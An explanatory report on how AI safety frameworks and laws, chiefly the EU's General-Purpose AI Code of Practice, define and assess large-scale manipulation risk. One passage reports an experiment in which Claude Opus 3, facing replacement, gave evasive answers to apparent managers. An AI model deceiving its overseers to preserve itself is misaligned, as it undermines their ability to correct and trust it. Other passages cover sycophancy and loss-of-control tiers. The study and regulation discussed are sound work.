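# How AI safety frameworks and laws treat the risk of large-scale manipulation

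## What manipulation risk is and how AI safety frameworks work

In AI governance, manipulation risk is the risk that a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, changes what large numbers of people believe or do by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Since 2023, the companies that develop the most capable models have published rules for finding and reducing severe risks, and governments have started to turn some of those rules into law. Most of the rules cover AI help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The European Union lists manipulation alongside those two dangers, California does not, and the large developers disagree about it.

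### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation with the example of a fitness coach who wants a client to exercise more. If the coach explains the proven health benefits, the client can weigh the evidence and decide. This is rational persuasion. If the coach shames the client about their body, the coach is exploiting a weakness, which is manipulation. Making up a medical study would be deception, which means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat deception as a kind of manipulation and use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. A coach can shame a client without lying, so a developer that checks its model only for false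 statements will miss a lot of manipulation.

Outside clear cases, manipulation is hard to distinguish from rational persuasion. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses a definition typical of recent research, in which rational persuasion openly engages a person's reasoning and manipulation covertly exploits it. But people commonly call nagging manipulative, even though a teenager who nags a parent for a phone hides nothing. That example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026), which sorts most philosophers' definitions into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. The entry gives familiar cases that each kind of definition gets wrong. For instance, graphic pictures of what smoking does to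 the body work partly on emotion, but it is far from obvious that a health warning manipulates anybody.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence. It also warns that measures to curb manipulation will probably curb useful educational, emotional and commercial applications, since a good tutor, for example, also has to influence people.

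*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm occurs when someone tries to subvert a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action damages the person's interests. Laws and safety frameworks mostly concern outcomes. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans manipulative practices only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. But people who test a model before release can reliably observe only how it behaves. Much of the dispute over whether to list manipulation as a risk comes from this gap between the outcomes that the rules address and the behavior that testers can observe.

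### Three routes to harm

The most familiar route is misuse, where a person uses a model to influence other people. A criminal might have it write messages that coax victims into sending money, or a political group might have it write posts for an influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert campaign to shift public opinion or behaviour. The targets may never learn that a model was involved. El-Sayed and colleagues include only text that a person can use as it stands, such as a ready-made campaign message, and exclude general advice on how to be persuasive.

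A model can also manipulate the person talking to it without any malicious user being involved. Developers train models partly on human feedback, which may reward them for flattering and agreeing with users, a tendency known as sycophancy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which products built to maximise engagement, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. Conversation also gives a model ways to influence people that a printed advertisement lacks. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a model can adjust to each reply and, over a long exchange, influence someone in steps too small to notice.

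A model might even manipulate people who work for its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that it would be shut down and replaced. When apparent managers asked what had happened to the new model, Claude Opus 3 gave evasive answers. Manipulation of this kind overlaps with loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

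Harm can also build up from influences that are each trivial. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so an effect that changed the mind of one user in a thousand would change 700,000 minds. Akbulut and colleagues say that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society. The harm could also be a general loss of trust in what people read and hear, rather than a false belief about a particular subject.

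These routes call for different remedies. A developer can close the account of someone who runs an influence operation. Flattery comes from the model's training and reaches ordinary users, so the developer has to fix it by retraining the model or redesigning the product. A slow effect on a whole population would not show up in any single conversation, so someone would have to compare many conversations or survey the people affected.

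### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for finding, testing and reducing severe risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. The December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares twelve frameworks. They vary a good deal, but most follow roughly the same sequence. Biological weapons illustrate this sequence best, because developers first designed it for risks of that kind.

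1. Name a risk. The developer describes a plausible path from the model to severe harm: say, a person with no specialist training uses the model's advice to produce and release a known pathogen.
2. Set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. In the policy that METR quotes, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, put one at the point where a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. What matters is how much the model adds. OpenAI measures this against the tools available in 2021, Amazon against internet search and other public sources.
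3. Test the model. Structured tests, or model evaluations, include questions written with biologists and uplift trials, which look at how much the model helps novices. Nobody makes a weapon; the tasks are stand-ins. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability, since a half-hearted test would make a dangerous model look safe. They may also measure propensity, which is how readily a model does something as distinct from how well it can do it.
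4. Apply safeguards. A developer whose model reaches the threshold might train it to refuse, filter its answers or restrict access to vetted users. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief with a copy could run it without the filters.
5. Decide on release. The developer judges the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards, and holds the model back if there is too much of it. OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a model above its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, and for halting development in eight.

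Manipulation is hard to fit into this sequence at several points. A threshold needs a baseline, and it is unclear whether that should be the influence of a leaflet, a skilled campaigner or an advertising agency. Direct tests of influence need human volunteers, and researchers cannot ethically do them real harm. Safeguards are also harder to design, because a filter on pathogen instructions gets in the way of relatively few users, while a filter on persuasive writing would block an ordinary use of language models.

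A developer can still set a threshold for manipulation. Google DeepMind has one, which it calls exploratory, for models that can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. But of the frameworks METR compared, only Google DeepMind's and the chip maker NVIDIA's list manipulation among the risks they cover.

### Who carries a duty, and how firmly it binds

A rule on manipulation can apply to the developer, to a company that builds a product on the developer's model, or to the platform where the output circulates, and each controls different things. The developer can test and retrain the model before anyone uses it. The maker of a companion app chooses the app's personality, its audience and whether to reward long sessions. A social network can see hundreds of accounts coordinating their posts, which the developer usually cannot, and it decides how widely those posts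 spread. If a developer releases a model's weights to the public, anyone can run the model privately, and the developer can no longer see how people use it.

The AI Act similarly divides duties between providers, which develop an AI system, and deployers, which use one in their business. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives an example of each. The provider of a chatbot must build in a notice that the user is talking to a machine. A shop that uses AI cameras to read customers' emotions and aim advertisements at them is a deployer and must put up a sign.

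Rules also differ in how firmly they bind companies. A company can rewrite its own voluntary policy, and all twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates, whereas a law is mandatory. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the "EU code") falls in between. Signing is optional, but it brings what CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the code complies with the AI Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta said it would, must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

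Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory of the chapter must assess. Signatories choose how much risk is acceptable, as they would under a voluntary policy, but they must set the level in advance. California's law SB 53 makes self-written policies binding in a different way, by requiring large developers to publish a framework and then comply with it.

### The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code of conduct

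Two international agreements pushed companies towards this kind of risk management without settling which risks they had to cover. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. AGORA archived the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable. In the extreme, it promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

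That last promise is strong, but the commitments don't list the risks it applies to. Companies set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments where appropriate, and explain how they chose them. The governments at Seoul were slightly more specific. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, listed six signatories that had not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

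The G7 countries issued the Hiroshima code of conduct as voluntary guidance in October 2023. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out its eleven actions. The action on testing lists risks that include CBRN risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and threats to democratic values, "including the facilitation of disinformation". The list does not name manipulation, and disinformation is the closest item to it.

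However, organisations agree only to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". Under the code, they should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, but the code has no capability thresholds and does not tie release to any particular test result. A company could leave manipulation out of its safety framework without breaking either agreement.

### From 2023 to 2026

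Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and the G7 issued the Hiroshima code a month later. The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024, and the AI Act entered into force that August. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. The European Commission released its code of practice on 10 July 2025, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. That September Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold, and California enacted SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk without mentioning manipulation. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Those rules require providers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for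 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August.

Four positions on manipulation risk have emerged. The first is that developers should assess the risk before release, as the EU code and a few company frameworks provide. The second, held by OpenAI, is that use rules and monitoring are better tools. The third, reflected in California's law, is that catastrophic-risk law should cover dangers other than manipulation. The fourth is that the law should regulate manipulative products and practices, regardless of the underlying model.

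## Why the EU code lists manipulation beside biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks

Under the EU code, a developer that signs the safety chapter must assess each of its most capable models for harmful manipulation, even if it thinks the model poses no such risk. The same rule applies to the code's three other "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, and cyber offence. The articles of the AI Act contain no such list and define systemic risk only in general terms. The experts who drafted the code decided that manipulation met that definition, although Microsoft and others told them it did not.

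### From the AI Act to the list of four

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) draws three conditions from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the Act. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", which includes the products that other companies build on a model.

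A model belongs to the regulated class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes this figure as an initial threshold that should change with the technology. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) notes that a developer may argue to the Commission that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. But that argument concerns the model as a whole, so a developer can't use it to drop manipulation and keep the other three risks.

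activeMind.legal's *Article 55* gives the two central duties for developers of models in the class. The developer must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" from developing, marketing or using it.

Recital 110, part of the preamble that explains the Act, gives examples of systemic risks. They include major accidents, harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content. The recital also lists risks that international bodies had already identified, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and disinformation that threatens democratic values. The wording on disinformation is close to that of the G7's Hiroshima code. Neither text mentions manipulation.

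The EU code turns these examples into a fixed list. Under Measure 2.1, signatories compile a list of possible risks from the broad types in Appendix 1.1 and judge which are systemic for their model. They then add the four risks in Appendix 1.4, regardless of that judgment. A developer therefore cannot decide at the outset that manipulation is irrelevant, though its view of the risk still affects how much work it does, since scrutiny under the code should be proportionate to the risk.

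Threats to democratic processes and public mental health also appear in Appendix 1.1, along with privacy, freedom of expression, concentration of power, and radicalising or false content. Signatories must consider these when they list possible systemic risks, but they may conclude that a particular one is not systemic. A harm outside the definition of manipulation can therefore still be assessed, though the requirement is weaker.

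### What the definition covers

The manipulation entry in Appendix 1.4 covers risks from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". This distortion can be aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

What the code counts as manipulation depends mostly on the term "strategic distortion", which its glossary does not define. "Strategic" suggests that someone, or perhaps the model, is pursuing an aim, which would exclude accidental influence. "Distortion" suggests that people end up with beliefs or choices they would not have reached by thinking clearly, which would exclude a health campaign that gives accurate facts. Both readings are plausible, but developers have to interpret the term themselves.

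The code's entry on manipulation covers changes in either behaviour or beliefs, so a campaign that frightened people out of voting would qualify even if it changed nobody's opinion of the candidates. The code gives no figure for a "large population" and no examples of high-stakes decision-makers, though ministers, judges and central bankers are obvious ones. The executives who decide whether to release a model might also count. If so, the entry would overlap with the one on loss of control, which mentions deception as a possible cause.

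The list of means includes persuasion without qualification, and El-Sayed and colleagues use that term to include honest argument. So only the word "distortion" distinguishes manipulation from a good speech.

The entry also covers "significantly enhancing capabilities" for all three means, particularly in conversations of several exchanges and where people are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it. The word "particularly" makes these features points of emphasis rather than conditions, so a single message or an open appeal could still fall within the entry. According to its last sentence, such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, including by exploiting people based on protected characteristics such as religion or disability.

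Despite its title, the entry sets no minimum level of harm. Readers have to infer one from elsewhere in the code, which says signatories should resolve doubts about Appendix 1 by considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk.

The CBRN and cyber entries both include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the impact such actors could achieve. A developer can test for this fairly directly with an uplift trial. The manipulation entry mentions neither malicious actors nor barriers, so it can also cover a model that manipulates people without anyone directing it.

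The phrase "significantly enhancing" also makes the manipulation entry harder to apply, because it implies a comparison but the entry gives no baseline. The barriers to manipulation are already low, since anybody can write a misleading post, and what matters is how well the post works. The entry's outcome is also vaguer. The CBRN entry describes an attack or accident and the cyber entry a large-scale attack, while the manipulation entry describes distorted beliefs or behaviour, which may or may not lead to anything worse.

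### Four hard cases

Suppose a political party runs a clearly labelled chatbot that argues with voters about tax. The chatbot uses persuasion on a large population over many turns. If its claims are true and voters know whom it works for, it is hard to find any distortion. But the chatbot might also infer from each voter's replies which true facts will persuade them, and leave out the rest. Voters would know that a party was trying to persuade them but couldn't detect how the chatbot chose its arguments, so the label is evidence against manipulation but doesn't rule it out.

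Using covert bots in a local election is plainly strategic and deceptive, but it may be too small to qualify, since a town of 20,000 may not be a large population and one council seat will hardly affect the EU market. However, the developer is assessing a model, not a single campaign. If the model can run a convincing covert campaign in one town at little cost, people could use it in a thousand towns, which is much closer to the spread at scale that Article 3(65) requires.

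A model that flatters its own users fits the definition worst, though it may affect the most people. It can change beliefs over long conversations in ways that users miss. But flattery can be an unintended by-product of training on human feedback, so a developer could reasonably read "strategic" as excluding it. Appendix 1.3 gives some support to the opposite reading. It lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive as a source of systemic risk, so evidently not every case requires a person who intends to manipulate. "Strategic" would also fit if a company knew that flattery kept people talking and left it in for that reason. If "strategic" doesn't fit, the harm belongs under public mental health in Appendix 1.1, where the developer has more discretion.

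Tailored deception of one minister clearly fits the entry, because a minister is a high-stakes decision-maker. But the Act also requires an impact that can spread at scale. Appendix 1.2 may resolve this, because it lists "asymmetric impact", where a few events do disproportionate damage, among the characteristics that contribute to systemic risk. For example, a model that deceived only a health minister could harm many people if its false briefing led the minister to cancel a vaccine order.

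### How the entry changed between drafts

Thirteen independent experts drafted the whole code, and their first reasons for including manipulation are in the second draft of December 2024. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) called the risk "large-scale, harmful manipulation" and described it as manipulation that endangers fundamental rights or democratic values, such as large-scale election interference or coordinated campaigns. It is unclear whether deceiving a single minister would have qualified. The mandatory list then had five entries, and the fifth was large-scale illegal discrimination.

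The draft set out the considerations behind the list. Some concerned the nature of a risk, such as whether it develops quickly or is hard to reverse, and these remain in the final Appendix 1.2. Others were practical, including whether major international documents, among them the Hiroshima code, recognised the risk. The drafters also considered whether developers had, or could reasonably develop, methods to assess it, and whether existing work had shown that at least parts of it could be assessed. They accepted that a developer might in some cases be able to assess a risk but not reduce it. The final Appendix 1 still refers to international approaches but omits the considerations about assessment, which critics of the manipulation entry emphasise most.

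The third draft followed in March 2025, after 336 submissions on the second, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025). It listed the four mandatory risks that remain in the code, dropped "large-scale" from the name of the manipulation entry, and moved discrimination to an optional list. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, quotes the drafters as saying that the risks on the optional list were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws".

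Compared with the second draft, the final text of July 2025 adds high-stakes decision-makers, personalised targeting, multi-turn interaction and influence that people cannot detect. It also replaces election interference with a general reference to democratic processes. The second draft stressed that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", since many of them, including persuasion, are important for beneficial uses. The final entry counts a significant enhancement of persuasive capability as part of the risk. The two can be reconciled by reading the final entry's sentence on capabilities together with the requirement of strategic distortion, but a developer that looked only at that sentence could end up treating every more articulate model as more dangerous.

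### Objections from industry and civil society

In an unsigned paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Microsoft asked the drafters to take manipulation off the mandatory list and make it a factor that developers were encouraged to consider. The company's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). Microsoft argued that manipulation does not meet the first condition in the Act's definition because it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It added that manipulative behaviour typically emerges once a company has built a model into a product, so tests of the bare model reveal little, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative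 techniques in AI systems.

Two months earlier, in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), Microsoft had argued, without mentioning manipulation, that duties should apply only to the model. Industry bodies such as eco, a German association of about 1,000 internet companies, took a similar view. eco's *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) called the definition too broad and said that developers cannot foresee every use of a model.

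The point about products is strong for companion apps, where much depends on the maker's design, but weaker for influence operations, where someone can post a model's text directly. CDT also offers a reply, although it was writing about discrimination and privacy. If a risk comes from the underlying model, a company building a product on it may be unable to remove the risk by redesigning the product. Many products also fall outside the Act's stricter categories, so companies further down the chain may have no duty to check for the risk.

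Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article on the main platform for sharing open models, objected to putting manipulation on the mandatory list because it found no convincing evidence that the performance of the best models played a major role in problems such as misinformation on social platforms. It complained that the third draft left the definitions of "harmful" and "manipulation" to developers, whose commercial interests might conflict with public health. Without agreed methods, it argued, large companies could produce results that looked relevant, while small and open developers could not show that they had met their obligations. It said much the same about CBRN and loss of control, and accepted only cyber offence as concrete enough to be mandatory. It suggested moving the other three risks to the optional list, at least until a review in two years.

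The final code addresses part of this. It names targets and means, which gives developers less freedom to define the risk in a way that excludes their models, although "strategic distortion" is still open to broad interpretation. To deal with the lack of evidence, the code relies on the precautionary principle. Signatories recognise the principle's importance where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and take account of where adoption and research are heading. This gives them a reason to investigate manipulation before the evidence is in, but it does not help a small developer that has no accepted test to run.

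Civil society groups mostly objected that the mandatory list was too short. CDT thought the drafters had read the Act too narrowly by requiring that a risk arise from a model's most advanced capabilities, when the Act says that systemic risk also grows with reach. It cited research in which larger models showed more prejudice against African-American English as evidence that discrimination can also worsen with scale. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, argued that developers must address manipulation wherever a model could reasonably be used for it, even if they didn't design the model to manipulate. It feared that harms would go unnoticed if companies could choose which risks to assess.

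CDT's complaint reveals an inconsistency. The drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list partly because other laws dealt with it, but they kept manipulation on the list even though Microsoft made the same argument about it, citing the ban in Article 5. One possible justification is that skill at persuasion is more clearly an advanced capability than bias is. The drafters don't give this reason in the final code, where they write only that the four risks follow from the types, nature and sources of systemic risk and from international approaches.

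### Who has signed, and what binds the rest

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Microsoft therefore accepted the entry on manipulation, which it had asked the drafters to move. OpenAI is also bound by the entry, although it had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the code came out. Many of the smaller signatories have little to do under the safety chapter, which the Commission says is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

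Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety chapter. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI said part of the code promotes safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". xAI objected to the rest of the code, so it took on the duty to assess manipulation but must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

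The Commission lists only the companies that have signed the code. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, is absent. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent, and *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists them as non-signatories. NVIDIA is absent too, although its own framework covers manipulation.

Companies that decline to sign give up the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). That certainty is limited, because under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories also get a simpler relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether they adhere to the code. A non-signatory must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain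 how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

Article 55 binds signatories and non-signatories alike, but the Act does not explicitly require them to assess manipulation. Meta, a non-signatory, could argue, as Microsoft did, that manipulation falls outside Article 3(65). But the AI Office treats the code as an adequate way to comply, and a gap analysis would show that the risk was missing. In practice, providers in this class that have not signed have to justify leaving out a risk that signatories must assess.

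Signatories can withdraw at any time, and if the code changes, they can choose whether to sign the new version. The AI Office has said it will review the code at least every two years, which puts the first review at about July 2027.

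## What developers must do under the EU code once manipulation is on the list

Before a company that has signed the safety chapter releases a model in the EU, it must describe how the model could lead to large-scale manipulation, test for this, estimate the risk, compare the result with a limit it set beforehand, and explain its decision to the AI Office. It must keep monitoring the risk after release. Most of these steps leave the developer plenty of freedom. Setting the limit leaves less, because Measure 4.1 requires it to be a measurable level of manipulative ability. This is the hardest step to carry out for manipulation.

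The developer sets out its limits and planned safeguards in a safety framework, which it must send to the AI Office without redactions within five business days of approving it. It carries out a full assessment at least before each release and runs lighter tests at points it chooses during training. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025, last updated in November) is a template with sample wording for many of these requirements. METR says it doesn't consider the template state of the art and wouldn't recommend it if the rules did not exist.

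### From scenarios to risk estimates

Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and leaves their number and detail to the developer. A useful manipulation scenario would specify who is trying to influence whom, through what channel, what the targets then do and why that is harmful. For example, a foreign intelligence agency might use a model to run thousands of fake accounts that argue with individual voters for weeks before a referendum. The later steps build on these scenarios, so a developer that writes only election scenarios has little reason to test whether its model makes lonely users dependent on it.

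People could disagree about whether the campaign in the referendum scenario changed the result. Scenarios for cyber and biological risk have clearer outcomes, such as METR's examples of a power cut lasting more than a week and a novice making a dangerous pathogen.

Under Measure 3.1, the developer gathers information that does not depend on its own model, from sources such as published research, incident databases and comparisons with rival products. Samwald and colleagues also suggest surveys and interviews about how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. These suit manipulation better than most of the other risks, because users who know nothing about nerve agents can still describe a chatbot that kept them talking when they wanted to leave. However, surveys and interviews miss influence that users didn't notice.

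Measure 3.2 covers model evaluations. A developer can test what the model is able to do, what it tends to do, what its setup lets it do (such as posting online), and how it affects people. The evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. This standard is awkward for manipulation because developers have yet to agree on a best practice. Results must also hold outside the test, but a volunteer who argues with a chatbot for ten minutes is in a very different position from a voter who has been chatting to a friendly stranger for a month.

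Testers must match the efforts of the people who might misuse the model. In the referendum scenario, that means removing the model's refusals, giving it data about voters and letting it hold long conversations, since an intelligence agency would do all three. The team needs expertise in the risk, and a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field is enough to qualify. For manipulation, this presumably means psychologists or political scientists as well as engineers. The code says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Twenty days might be enough for a short persuasion experiment, but not for measuring how a year of using a companion app affects people.

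Developers must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is no riskier than an accepted earlier model or they cannot find anyone qualified. To use the second exception, they must search early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Measure 3.3 then requires risk modelling, which means tracing the steps by which the model could cause harm. Someone making a biological weapon has to obtain materials, produce the agent and release it, and failure at any step stops the attack. In a manipulation campaign, the operator has to produce messages, get them in front of people and convince enough of those people to act. The developer can test the messages and use volunteers to measure how convincing they are. It knows much less about how many people a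 campaign would reach, because that depends on social networks and the operator's budget.

Finally, Measure 3.4 requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may use words or numbers, and the code's examples range from "moderate" to percentages combined with damage in euros. Estimates for manipulation will probably be verbal, because the harm from a distorted referendum is harder to express in money than the harm from a ransomware attack. This makes the duty easier to meet but harder to check, since two companies could look at the same evidence, call the risk "moderate" and "critical", and both say they had followed the measure.

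### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 requires post-market monitoring, which may produce better evidence about manipulation than anything the developer does before release. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and watching social media for patterns of use. A company that runs its own chatbot must monitor the model there too. It can look for hundreds of accounts requesting similar political posts, or for users whose conversations become longer and more distressed. It can't see much of what happens on other companies' platforms or on computers running a downloaded copy.

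The developer must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model after release. The access must cover the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the written reasoning each produces before answering. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Academics could use this access for long studies that a release schedule rules out. But the code does not define an adequate number, and the developer sets the selection criteria, so the amount of outside evaluation depends heavily on the developer.

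### The measurable tier

Under Measure 4.1, the developer must say in advance how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable. For manipulation, it must do this using "systemic risk tiers", the code's term for capability thresholds. Each tier must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

The requirement to base tiers on capability suits misuse better than flattery. Almost any fluent model can flatter people, and the harm depends on how readily it does so and how the company has designed the product. The developer may add propensity, risk estimates or other measures to a tier, but can't use them instead of capability. A tier defined only as "the model flatters users in more than 5% of conversations" would therefore not meet the requirement.

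The code does not define "measurable", but a tier for "highly persuasive" models is clearly too loose unless the developer names a test and a score. The code does not prescribe either one, or specify which people to compare the model with. A cautious company could set the tier at the skill of an average salesman, while a less cautious one could set it at the skill of the best propagandist in history. The main protection against setting the tier too high is that the developer must justify to the AI Office how its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

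Because one tier must lie beyond the model's present ability, the developer has to describe what a more dangerous model would look like. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, though it may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities. If a new model passes every tier, the developer has to add a higher one, so it cannot stop measuring on the grounds that all modern models are persuasive.

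Measure 4.1 allows an alternative to tiers where they don't suit a risk, but only for risks outside the specified four. A developer that decides its model poses a systemic risk to public mental health can argue that no sensible tier exists and use another criterion, such as a panel's judgement. It can't make that argument about manipulation, even where the evidence and the measurement problems are much the same. It must therefore define tiers for manipulation, although the risk is poorly understood.

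METR's template shows how uneven the available material is. The November 2025 version offers sample content for each of the four specified risks:

| Risk | Sample tier | Suggested tests or studies | Sample scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solves, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that take a median expert 8 hours; a second tier at 40 hours | 2 | 4 |
| CBRN | Makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people | 4 | 2 |
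| Loss of control | Completes, with 50% reliability, machine learning projects that take experts at least 40 hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed; a separate tier for sabotage | 10 | 11 |
| Harmful manipulation | Left blank | 2 | 0 |

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* has no manipulation tier, only the code's definition, a note that someone should define a measurable tier, and three dots. An undated earlier version, based on the code's third draft, contained a manipulation tier with a comment that it was vague. The cyber tier in that version was also loose, referring to attacks with the sophistication of "nation-state cyber operations". METR later replaced the cyber wording with a number of hours but removed the manipulation wording without replacing it. This suggests that a good manipulation tier is hard to write, since METR specialises in this work and had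 at least two attempts, but it doesn't prove that nobody can write one.

The newer version does mention persuasion elsewhere. Under loss of control, it lists "extreme and/or superhuman" ability in a field such as persuasion as one of the signs that a model has reached the sabotage tier. METR does not define that level either.

### Deciding whether to release, and with what safeguards

The developer must leave a safety margin between the measured risk and the limit. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people get around. This margin matters a lot for manipulation because experiments on human volunteers produce noisy results.

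Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, both individually and overall. Otherwise it must take the necessary steps, such as restricting the model, adding safeguards or recalling a model already on the market, and then assess the risks again. The company states in its framework which safeguards it would need at each risk tier, and a model that has reached a tier can still be released if those safeguards reduce the risk enough.

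Measure 5.1 suggests safeguards that include refusals, filters, access limits and filtering of the training data. Several of these work better for biological risk than for manipulation. Under METR's template, developers would remove hazardous biology from the training data and check the identity of customers who want advanced help with it. Developers have no comparable way to remove persuasion, which runs through novels, sermons, court judgments and most of the internet. Identity checks would also be hard to justify for persuasive writing, since people want help with everyday tasks such as cover letters.

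METR's sample safeguards for manipulation are accordingly milder. Some cover the developer's own conduct, such as not training the model to secretly influence users' opinions and publishing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Others include filters, a ban on manipulative uses, and cooperation with companies that offer the model to large audiences. The November 2025 version added monitoring for large-scale political propaganda. The code encourages methods that reduce a risk without harming useful abilities, and acknowledges that these take more effort. For manipulation, that probably means acting on signs of deception or coordination, such as false identities, rather than on persuasive writing itself.

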